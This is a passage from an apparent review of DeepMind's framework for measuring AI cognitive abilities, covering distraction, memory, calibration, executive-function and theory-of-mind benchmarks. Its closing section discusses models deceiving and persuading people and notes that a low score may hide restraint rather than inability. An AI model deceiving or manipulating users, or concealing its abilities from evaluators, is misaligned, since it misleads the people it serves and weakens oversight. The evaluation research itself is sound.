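A simple way to isolate selective attention is to ask the same question twice, the second time with irrelevant material added. The knowledge and reasoning needed stay the same, so a drop in accuracy points to distraction. *Back to the Question* (2026) did this with images. Averaged over three small models, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with one irrelevant image and by 13.3 with five. Some of the loss came from picking the wrong image. With five irrelevant images, LLaVA-OV identified the relevant one only 26 to 34% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL identified it more than 81% of the time but still lost accuracy.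 Removing the other images after a correct choice fully restored Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy, so they had interfered even when the model had identified the relevant one.

Jin and colleagues included a similar task for hearing. A model listens to a long conversation containing a short burst of unrelated words, then has to recall only those words. Six models scored above 87% and another six scored far below 10%. RAIL counts this as a memory task. It does need memory, but a model that cannot pick the words out of the conversation will fail however good its memory is. An evaluator could separate the two abilities by playing the same words without the conversation.

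This psychological sense of "attention" is different from the operation of the same name inside a transformer, the design behind most current language models. There, attention is a calculation that determines how much each token contributes to the processing of another. The model gives each token $j$ a weight when it processes token $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

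Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the model computes from the two tokens, and the sum runs over all the tokens available to token $i$. The weights add up to one. The model mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights, and repeats the calculation many times in each layer. This operation does not guarantee that a system will ignore irrelevant information, and a system might do so well without it.

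A model's attention weights are only loosely related to its selective attention. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems with useless additions, such as the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The models put much more weight on the distracting tokens when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. But in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), models gave little weight to irrelevant text placed before a question, and the text still reduced their preference for the right answer. The researchers then replaced the output of the attention operation in the middle layers with its output from a run without the irrelevant text. This recovered 41 to 90% of the loss, but the same change also removed 45 to 87% of the benefit of useful text. Evaluators therefore can't infer a system's selective attention from its attention weights and have to test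 its behavior.

Distraction tests do not cover stimulus-driven attention, and a system could do well on them by ignoring everything it was not told to look at. Burnell and colleagues stress that good attention balances avoiding distraction with staying alert to change. To test that balance, an evaluator could give an agent a long online form to fill in and display a message halfway through. In some trials the message would be an advertisement, which the agent should ignore. In others it would be a notice that a newer form had replaced this one, and the agent should stop.

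## Learning, memory and reasoning

An agent that sees the notice about the newer form still has to take in what has changed, remember it, and work out what to do with the half-finished old form. Burnell and colleagues assign these tasks to learning, memory and reasoning. Tests of the three tend to overlap, because a system can only remember what it has learned and often reasons about what it remembers.

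### Learning

Learning is the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction. The appendix lists six kinds.

| Kind | What the system learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept formation | The key features of a category or idea | Working out from ten cases what makes an invoice suspicious |
| Associative learning | Which things occur together | Noticing that a website slows down whenever a backup starts |
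| Reinforcement learning | Which actions bring rewards or penalties | Bluffing less after losing several hands of poker |
| Observational learning | A skill, by watching others | Copying a colleague's way of folding boxes |
| Procedural learning | A skill, by practising it | Typing faster after a week on a new keyboard |
| Language learning | Words and grammar, including those of programming languages | Picking up the commands of an unfamiliar program |

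To isolate learning, evaluators need material that no system could already know. They might invent a language with 40 words and three grammar rules, test a system on it before and after a short lesson, and score the improvement. The second test should use sentences that were not in the lesson, so that the system has to apply the rules instead of copying. Without the first test, evaluators could mistake good guesses for fast learning if the grammar happened to resemble Turkish.

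A language model can learn in training, within a conversation, or across conversations. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The model keeps what it learns this way, but training normally ends before the public uses it. Within a conversation, the weights stay fixed and the model uses the conversation's text. It can use a new word correctly after someone defines it, but the definition doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training and within a conversation. They think a robust system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time, which researchers call continual learning.

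*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes continual learning as a repeated update:

$$(W_{\text{new}},\ M_{\text{new}}) = U(W_{\text{old}},\ M_{\text{old}},\ E)$$

Here $W$ is the model's weights, $M$ is what the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and $E$ is its latest experience. The update $U$ can change $W$, $M$ or both. Changing the weights is risky because training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, as researchers found in 1989. The three studies below kept the weights fixed, so their agents could learn only through saved text and files.

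Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents gain from experience in six domains, including disease forecasting, poker and software engineering. Each domain has regularities that a system can discover only by working in it, such as an opponent's strategy. Every system worked through a series of problems with its history available, and also met each problem from a fresh start. The researchers then calculated its gain:

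$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{experienced}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

The two $\bar r$ terms are the system's average scores with and without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. A system that averages 40 points out of 100 without experience and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, did about that well, gaining 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple method beats software built to manage memories, but their results are more mixed when the model is the same. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gained 20.1%, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2%, and two other memory methods gained about 8%. Each series had only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything. An agent with a year's work behind it could not fit its whole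 history in the context. A gain of 100% is probably out of reach, because even a perfect learner starts out knowing nothing about the domain.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents, including Claude Code with the newer Opus 5, on series of related machine-learning problems. One run of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while another started afresh every time. Each problem had a time limit, usually 30 minutes. After a quarter of that time, the runs that kept their history led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and the run with history was still ahead for only two of the five agents.

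An agent scored zero until its first valid solution. With experience, the two agents that benefited most reached that point about nine minutes sooner, which probably explains some of the early lead. When Qin and colleagues varied what agents remembered, relevant lessons from earlier problems changed how the agents searched but did not consistently improve their final results. The researchers therefore treat retaining knowledge and using it as separate abilities. A clearer sign of accumulating experience came from artificial problems with a known common structure, where four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later problem than on the first.

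*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer tasks. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in one job, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments and finished 28 tasks, even with feedback and a second try. The median pass rate across systems was 62.5% for the first assignment and 8.3% for all five. This drop could occur without a failure to learn, because an agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five only 9.5% of the time, and later assignments also have more requirements. No agent in the study started each task afresh for comparison, so the results show how well agents do long jobs but not how much they learned along the way.

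Current agents can therefore carry useful experience from one task to the next, which saves them time. The evidence that this improves their final work is weak, and the three studies did not test whether agents improve steadily over months on a job. None of the studies included GPT-6 Astra or an agent that updates its own weights. Most of their tasks also mix several of the six kinds of learning, so it is hard to tell from the results which kind is weak.

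### Telling a learning failure from a memory failure

Burnell and colleagues distinguish learning (acquiring knowledge) from memory (maintaining it). They accept that the two may be hard to separate in a test, but describe one clear failure of each. A system fails at learning if it can recall its old knowledge but does not update it, and at memory if it learned something and later lost it.

One of the tasks that Asawa and colleagues set can serve as an example. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, in which electronics prices are in cents and other prices in dollars. Halfway through, tables get new names and some columns get new formats. Suppose the electronics prices change to dollars, and at the end the agent reports a $300 camera as costing $3. An evaluator could look for the cause in three steps:

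1. Check the agent's answers from before the change. If it converted cents correctly then, it had learned the old format and could recall it.
2. Check its answers soon after it saw evidence of the new format. If it was still dividing by 100, it had failed to learn the change.
3. If it got those answers right and only later went back to dividing by 100, it had learned the change and forgotten it, which is a memory failure.

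Asawa and colleagues report that the systems often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong, which is closer to the learning failure.

The second step is less informative for a language model than for a person, because the evidence of the change may still be in the model's context. A correct answer might then show only that the model can read. A fair memory test has to remove that text first, for example by starting a new conversation. The paper's distinction also leaves out the possibility that an agent has learned and remembered the change but isn't using it. Such an agent might correctly say that prices are now in dollars and still divide by 100 in its next calculation.

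### Memory

Burnell and colleagues suggest judging memory by how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. Psychologists often divide human memory into a short-term store, which holds a few items for seconds, and a long-term store, which can last a lifetime. A language model's context fits neither category, which shows why Burnell and colleagues avoid this brain-based division. The context can hold an entire book word for word, far more than a person's short-term memory, but it is gone when the conversation ends. Evaluators can instead test the same information after a minute, a day and a month and record how accuracy changes.

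The appendix instead divides memory mainly by what a system remembers: facts, events, skills and intentions. It lists forgetting as a further ability.

**Semantic memory** is knowledge of facts that are not tied to a particular event, from common sense to law and medicine. One obvious way to test it alone is to ask factual questions with web search turned off, since otherwise the test measures search. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) set 2,104 such questions, all with answers in Wikipedia, and kept half of them private. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. The researchers selected questions that were hard for open-source models, so these scores would be higher on ordinary questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

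A wrong answer does not show whether a model lacks the fact or has stored it but can't retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these cases for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the source text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it either complete the statement or answer a question about it. If the model usually succeeded at either, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked four questions about the fact without the text. Two were reversed, such as asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band first played. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without extra reasoning before the answer ("thinking"). Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly.

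The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions, so one awkwardly worded question could produce a recall failure. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more convincing, because the same definitions apply to both. The leading models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but the gap in recall between them often exceeded 25%. DeepMind's definition of memory includes retrieval, so a model that has a fact but can't produce it still loses marks for memory.

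**Episodic memory** covers particular events, including how they looked and sounded, their order and where things were. Invented events make a good test because a model cannot have read about them in training. EPBench, one of 22 datasets in *LMEB* (2026), gives each invented event a time, a place, people and details. But *LMEB* tests embedding models, which are used to find stored text relevant to a question. A high score would show that an embedding model can find the right record, which is only part of remembering an event.

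**Procedural memory** stores the action patterns behind a skill. An evaluator could have an agent practise a 12-step task in unfamiliar software until it makes no mistakes, then set the task again a month later without instructions. An agent that had saved the steps in a file would pass. Mechanisms don't matter under the framework, so this would count as memory, but the people in the comparison group would then need to be allowed notes too.

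**Prospective memory** is remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when you reach the shop. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) explains that psychologists divide it into forming the intention, retaining it, starting the action and carrying it out. An agent can therefore remember an intention perfectly and still fail to act on it at the right time.

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted a psychological test in which people go through a simulated week. At each of 80 steps, an agent continues some everyday activity and decides whether any postponed task is due. The score is

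$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts tasks done at the right time, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed tasks. An agent with 60 correct actions, 20 false alarms and 20 misses would score 75%. The best of eight set-ups, in which the agent could choose to receive periodic prompts to check for changes, averaged 65.1% over eight models. The abstract credits that figure to a GPT-5.4 agent, but GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1% with this set-up. No set-up averaged more than 50% on tasks that carried over to another day, though there were only seven of these. When the cue was in a source the agent had to check for itself, other than the clock, no set-up exceeded 17%.

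*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared prospective memory with ordinary recall in the same conversations. For example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived. When asked directly about such details, GPT-4o was right at least 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of text, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest.

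This may not be a failure of memory, because DeepMind's definition concerns an action that someone has already planned, and the user in the taxi never asked for a reminder. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request for a reminder to similar scenarios, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 57.4% to 100% in the basic conversations. Much of its apparent forgetfulness therefore came from failing to recognize that a reminder was wanted, or from a tendency not to offer reminders unasked. With 40,000 tokens of conversation, its success rate with the explicit request fell to 80.6%, and that drop is better evidence of weak memory. Models can also give unnecessary reminders. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gave 98.2% of the necessary reminders in the standard version, but it was right in only 43.9% of cases where the danger had passed and it should have said nothing.

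Software around the model can do some of this work. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) moved the record of intentions into a separate store and used ordinary code to track which were still pending. With this setup, small models beat the best published result for large models on the simulated week.

**Forgetting** counts as an ability because outdated, wrong or irrelevant information interferes with storage and retrieval. An evaluator could give an agent a delivery address, correct it, and later have the agent place an order. The agent would fail if it sent the parcel to the old address. If it used the new one, it would pass, but it may still have the old address in memory. Rewarding the agent for using the right address is probably better than rewarding it for removing the old one, since an agent that still knows the old address can help trace a parcel sent there by mistake.

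### Reasoning

Reasoning is the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences. The appendix lists five kinds:

- Deductive reasoning reaches a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Every key on this ring opens a door in the east wing, and this key is on the ring, so it opens a door in the east wing.
- Inductive reasoning generalizes from cases, without certainty. The last 30 trains from this platform went north, so the next one will probably go north.
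- Abductive reasoning looks for the likeliest explanation. The street is wet but the roofs are dry, so a street-cleaning lorry has probably been past.
- Analogical reasoning uses one thing to draw conclusions about a similar one. More water flows through a wide pipe than a narrow one, so perhaps more current flows through a thick wire than a thin one.
- Mathematical reasoning covers calculation and basic algebra. If $3x + 4 = 19$, then $x = 5$.

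A task that isolates deduction might use invented words so that world knowledge doesn't help. For example, it could state that every dax is a wug and no wug is a fep, then ask whether a dax can be a fep. Evaluators should also set the same problem in other forms, including some where the valid conclusion is false in real life. Burnell and colleagues cite research showing that how a problem is presented can raise or lower the scores of both people and AI systems.

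Some tests built for learning and memory are also relevant to reasoning. In one part of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a user states a rule early on, such as that a deposit may be sent only after both sides sign the contract, and later proposes something that breaks it. GPT-4.1, now an old model, pointed out the conflict in 96.2% of cases when the proposal came alone, but in only 64.7% when it came with another request. The deduction is the same in both versions, so the drop is probably due to distraction rather than weak logic.

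Induction from messy evidence looks harder. Asawa and colleagues set a disease task in which systems had to find patterns that held across several medical studies containing misleading correlations. Experts judged the patterns learnable, but no system found them. An evaluator could call this a failure of inductive reasoning or of concept formation, which the framework classifies as part of learning. The two are hard to tell apart because forming a concept from examples is a kind of induction.

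Reasoning may also interfere with memory. Zhang and colleagues placed a competition mathematics problem between a detail and the point where the model needed it. A Qwen3 model gave the right reminder about 76% of the time after around 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% of the time after around 50,000. They argue that failed attempts at the problem leave less spare capacity than successful ones of the same length. The reminder rates were 37.8% across 143 failures and 47.1% across 272 successes, a difference that could be due to chance.

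### Whether pattern matching counts

Burnell and colleagues remark that automatic pattern matching would typically not count as reasoning, but this distinction is hard to apply when scoring a test. Suppose two systems correctly answer every logic problem they are given, one by working through the steps and the other by instantly matching each problem to similar ones. They get the same score if judged by what they accomplish, yet the remark implies that only the first is reasoning.

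The remark works better as advice to people who write tests. Simple pattern matching tends to fail on problems that look familiar but need a different answer. Qin and colleagues included such a problem as a control. Their agents had to find a series of equations that became simpler after a suitable change of variables, but the control lacked the symmetry that had helped before. An agent can get the control right if it checks first, but is likely to get it wrong if it automatically reuses the earlier trick. An evaluator can see this difference in the answers without knowing the mechanism.

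Applied consistently, the framework would count a system as reasoning if it passed every test of this kind, even if it worked by matching patterns. That would not be so strange, since the paper's appendix defines fluid reasoning, one of the abilities under problem solving, as identifying patterns and applying them to new problems.

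## Metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition

Burnell and colleagues class a system's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong as metacognition. This ability makes a system more useful, because even one that reasons well will get some answers wrong. Metacognition and executive functions are the last two of the eight basic faculties. Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, so a low score in either could come from a weakness in almost any of the others.

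### Metacognition

Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control. Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about its own limits, habits, ways of learning and memory contents. Monitoring includes noticing errors, judging how well it has learned something and where information came from, and estimating how likely an answer is to be right. Control means acting on this knowledge and monitoring, for example by correcting a mistake. A student uses all three when she knows she has trouble remembering dates, notices halfway down a page that she hasn't learned any, and starts the page again.

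*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) distinguishes answering correctly from monitoring whether one's answers are correct. If a model gets 90% of its answers right but is equally sure of all of them, its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong 10%. A task that isolates monitoring therefore has to hold accuracy constant. An evaluator could give each system 100 questions, set at a difficulty where it gets 60 right, and then have it withdraw 20 answers. Withdrawing answers at random would remove eight wrong ones on average, while perfect monitoring would remove 20 wrong ones.

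Most tests ask for a stated confidence instead. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, says each time that it is 80% sure, and gets 60 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Real systems are surer of some answers than others, so evaluators group answers with similar confidence into bins and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

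$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $n$ is the total number of answers, $|B_b|$ is the number in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average stated confidence, and $\bar y_b$ is the share that are right. If the same system gives 50% confidence on another 100 questions and gets 50 right, its error over all 200 is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0, or 0.10.

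A system that gets 60% of its answers right and says "60%" every time has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Two other measures, the Brier score and AUROC, help detect this. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. This system scores 0.24, and would score 0.28 if it said "80%" every time. To score below 0.24 without getting more answers right, it would have to give higher confidence, on average, to its right answers than to its wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5.

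ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models by Brier score on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and saying 25% each time. A human volunteer scored 0.105, but this was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the near tie tells us little about people in general. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which helps explain how Claude Opus 4.6 could share first place despite being underconfident on all four types of question.

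One type of question was meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models typically gave their confidence as 25%, but they were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe this as underconfidence. Another possibility is that the answer options contained clues, in which case the questions were not unknowable.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer gap between models and people. The study gave 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. On French general-knowledge questions, the models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.573, against 0.714 for people. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's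 confidence did. The models therefore had information about their accuracy that their stated confidence did not convey. None of the 54 is a leading system, and the largest has 141 billion parameters.

### Bets and the option to abstain

zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, gives two reasons to distrust a stated confidence. The number may be a by-product of training that means nothing to the model, and even a well-calibrated number may have no influence on what the model does next. A bet, or a choice between answering and abstaining, shows what confidence the system is acting on.

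The calculation is simple. Suppose a system gains one point for a right answer, loses $\lambda$ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If its confidence is $c$, it should answer when

$$c - \lambda(1-c) \ge 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and abstaining scores zero, a system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. A system that reports 60% confidence and answers anyway should expect to lose one point per question, since 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1. Either the 60% is not its real estimate or it is not using that estimate to decide whether to answer. By varying the penalty, an evaluator can find the confidence at which the system switches to abstaining. This assumes that the system chooses whether to answer so as to maximize its expected points. A very cautious system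 might abstain even at 85% confidence, and the evaluator could mistake its caution for low confidence.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran this test with penalties of up to 100 points, the highest of which puts the threshold at 99%. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. At penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on that exam, on a scale adjusted for penalty size. Its decisions to answer did not follow its stated confidence, and applying the threshold to that confidence would have raised its average to −0.09. Abstaining every time would have scored zero, so its stated confidence was also too high.

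Other evidence shows that models can act on their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the other explanations they tested. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also calculated the difference between its average internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

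The two studies used different models, but different instructions may also explain the contrast. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if no answer was clearly correct, or gave them an exact confidence threshold. Wang and colleagues left the models to work out the threshold from the penalty. Models may be able to follow a rule about when to abstain without being able to derive one.

Bets can also mislead as a measure of metacognition, because a model's bet can agree with its stated confidence while both predict correctness poorly. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and stated their confidence, and were told only afterwards that they could replace the answer with "I don't know". In four models that do not reason before answering, stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted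 correctness. The difference in AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 on a ten-step confidence scale. Evaluators should therefore check bets against the correct answers too. In CogBattery's wagering task, 37 of the 54 models, including some that did the underlying task accurately, always chose the same wager, so their bets carried no information.

### Executive functions

The appendix lists six executive functions.

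| Ability | What it involves | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting and maintenance | Choosing a goal and keeping to it | Keep a report under 500 words through ten rounds of edits |
| Planning | Working out a sequence of future actions | Put errands in order, given opening hours |
| Inhibitory control | Holding back a habitual response | Press a key for green but not for red |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching between tasks or ways of thinking | Sort cards by a rule that changes without warning |
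| Conflict resolution | Choosing between conflicting information, goals or responses | Name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue |
| Working memory | Manipulating information in the mind | Repeat a list of digits backwards |

Burnell and colleagues describe planning as building and pruning a tree of possible decisions. Five errands can be done in 120 orders, but if the bank is about to close and has to come first, only 24 remain. To isolate planning, an evaluator could supply every travel time and opening hour in a short table and ask only for the best order, so that the system would have little to remember and nothing to carry out.

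Working memory is on this list because it involves more than storage. Repeating 7-2-9-4 only requires a person to hold the digits, but saying them backwards also requires rearranging them. Results from CogBattery suggest that models can be good at repeating digits but poor at reversing them. With nine digits forwards, the models' accuracy was 75%, against 33% for people. With three digits backwards, it was 61%, against 96% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models throughout, so the forward task was little more than copying, and their difficulty with the backward task was in rearranging the digits.

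In the task with coloured words, called the Stroop test, Hou and colleagues gave the models each word together with a written label for its colour. When word and colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models' larger drop suggests very poor control of a habitual response, but it may partly reflect the change of format, because a model receives both the word and its colour as text, whereas a person reads the word and sees the colour. The models did not clearly do worse than people in the task of responding to one colour and holding back for others. They wrongly responded 25.4% of the time and people 21.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

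Hou and colleagues also sorted their 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, based on the area of psychology each task came from. A model's scores on the other tasks in a group did not predict its score on a given task reliably better than random groupings did. If this is also true of leading systems, an average score for executive functions may combine skills that are no more closely related in a machine than skills picked at random.

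The best-known test of cognitive flexibility is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a sorting rule from feedback and the rule then changes without warning. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists an old result in which ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25.1% after the rule switched from colour to shape.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, applied the same idea to newer agents. Ye gave an agent three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which was reliable at a time, and switched the reliable group without telling the agent. Ye also continued each run from the same point without the switch, so any difference between the two branches was due to the switch. zxsimon's Turn Bench tests flexibility through games whose goals or rules change midway.

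After the reliable group of tools changed to one that had never been reliable before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed the task on only 39% of turns, because it often did not try the new group. GPT-5.5 adapted well by that measure, completing the task on 87% of turns, but it wasted most of its calls. Only a quarter went to the reliable group, because it tended to call several groups on the same turn.

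Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had worked last and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score for how consistently it used the reliable group, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.14 to 0.86. It could evidently switch cleanly but tended not to without the instruction, so its first score partly reflected a propensity. But the instruction also revealed the strategy that the test was meant to elicit. Even with this help, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rose only from 0.25 to 0.32.

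### Problem solving

Problem solving relies heavily on planning, reasoning and learning from the material at hand. Burnell and colleagues break it into five steps, which the example of a flat with no hot water can illustrate:

1. Understand the problem. The radiators still work, so the boiler is running.
2. Retrieve relevant knowledge. Some boilers have a valve that switches between heating and hot water.
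3. Divide the problem into sub-goals. Find out whether the valve is stuck, then free or replace it.
4. Plan the actions. Turn off the power before opening the cover.
5. Carry out the plan.

No task can test a composite faculty separately from the faculties it draws on, but an evaluator can look for the step that fails by supplying the steps one at a time. If a system can fix a boiler only after someone mentions the valve, it either lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to retrieve it. If it also needs to be given the sub-goals, it has trouble breaking the problem into parts.

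The appendix lists five types of problem solving: fluid reasoning, mathematical problem solving, algorithmic problem solving (much of which is writing code), commonsense problem solving (about time, space, causes and the behaviour of objects), and knowledge discovery. Knowledge discovery is the ability to come up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions.

One way to test knowledge discovery is to set an unsolved problem. A system cannot have memorized the solution, so in that respect an unsolved problem is better than any held-out test.

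The choice of problem matters because fields differ in how quickly an attempt can be evaluated. Software can often check a mathematical proof step by step, so a system can quickly discard many failed attempts. Testing a new method for training AI models takes expensive experiments with noisy results, and the researcher has to judge which ideas are worth trying. A system could therefore be good at one kind of discovery and poor at the other.

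A cognitive profile might not show such a difference. Very few adults could prove a famous conjecture or invent a competitive training method, so nearly everyone in a human sample would score zero on both tasks. A system that made a little measurable progress on either task would outrank almost the whole sample, and so would a system that fully succeeded.

### Social cognition

Social cognition has three parts. Social perception means reading cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice. People and models did this when they judged whether two people were friends or strangers. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want, feel and intend. Social skills involve acting according to social norms, and include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion.

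The standard test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it, which requires separating what Sally believes from what is true. The task tests this well in a child who has never seen it, but language models have met many versions in training and may recognize the pattern. Nickel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, altered tasks of this kind and found that every model they tested performed much worse. Having the models reason step by step helped overall but made some altered versions harder.

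*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the story with a game in which two copies of a model try to pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one player is a surgeon and the other a chef, and the words are "scalpel", "oven", "knife" and "house". If each knows the other's job, "knife" is the natural choice because it suits both. If the surgeon knows the chef's job but the chef doesn't know the surgeon's, the surgeon should pick "oven", since the chef has no reason to think of surgery. If neither knows the other's job, both should avoid words tied to their own work and pick "house".

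Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models made it only about 20 to 30% of the time in the second. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. The game is harder to recognize from training data than a Sally-Anne story, but Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the scenarios, so its own word associations may have given it an advantage. The expected choice is also less obvious when neither player knows anything about the other. Rocca and colleagues based it on what a rational player should do and did not test whether people would choose the same way.

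In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models had to create beliefs in characters by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, a model could let him see it there, send him out and then move the machine. Some tasks required creating a belief about another character's belief. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants.

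This is probably the best of these results for comparing models with people, but it doesn't follow DeepMind's protocol. The people used a click-and-drag display while the models worked through text, and anyone who failed two simple screening tasks could not take part. Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's across five settings, such as a hotel and a hospital. On false-belief tasks, the standard deviation across settings was about four percentage points for GPT-5 and two for people. With only 88 such tasks per setting, chance could produce a spread of about four points, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5's ability is less general.

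Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about who believed what. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 of the 440 false-belief tasks but succeeded at 74 of those 102 when it had to act. Its answers were therefore a poor predictor of which beliefs it could bring about, which is a problem for tests that rely on questions alone.

*Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* reports that models were more persuasive than people in two experiments, including one that measured changes in participants' real beliefs. The researchers conclude that persuasion can work without explicit reasoning about the other person's mind, for example through rhetoric. A high score for persuasion is therefore not good evidence of theory of mind, and evaluators should test the two separately.

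### Deception as an ability

DeepMind's appendix defines deception as misleading others to achieve goals by hiding or disguising intentions or actions. It notes that deception and persuasion could both count as harmful capabilities, depending on the context. Both are included because the list covers what people can do, whether or not they should. Some deception is harmless, such as bluffing at cards or keeping a surprise party secret. Developers would also want to know whether a system could deceive people in harmful ways before releasing it.

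The work by Slater and colleagues shows why ability and propensity need separate tests. GPT-5 created false beliefs because it was instructed to, and the researchers acknowledge that this is no evidence of when a model would be inclined to do so. They see it as a positive sign for alignment that every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones. That seems too optimistic. Creating a false belief is harder because the model has to control what a character doesn't see, and people showed the same difference. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable of the six models.

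Deception also complicates the scoring of social cognition. A system that became better at deceiving people would score higher relative to humans, although many users would consider it more dangerous. As with persuasion, a low score could reflect restraint rather than inability. Evaluators could reduce these problems by using games in which the rules allow bluffing, counting refusals separately from failed attempts, and reporting deception scores separately. To measure a system's propensity to deceive, they would need situations in which lying would help the system but nobody has told it to lie.

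## The test tasks and what counts as the system under test

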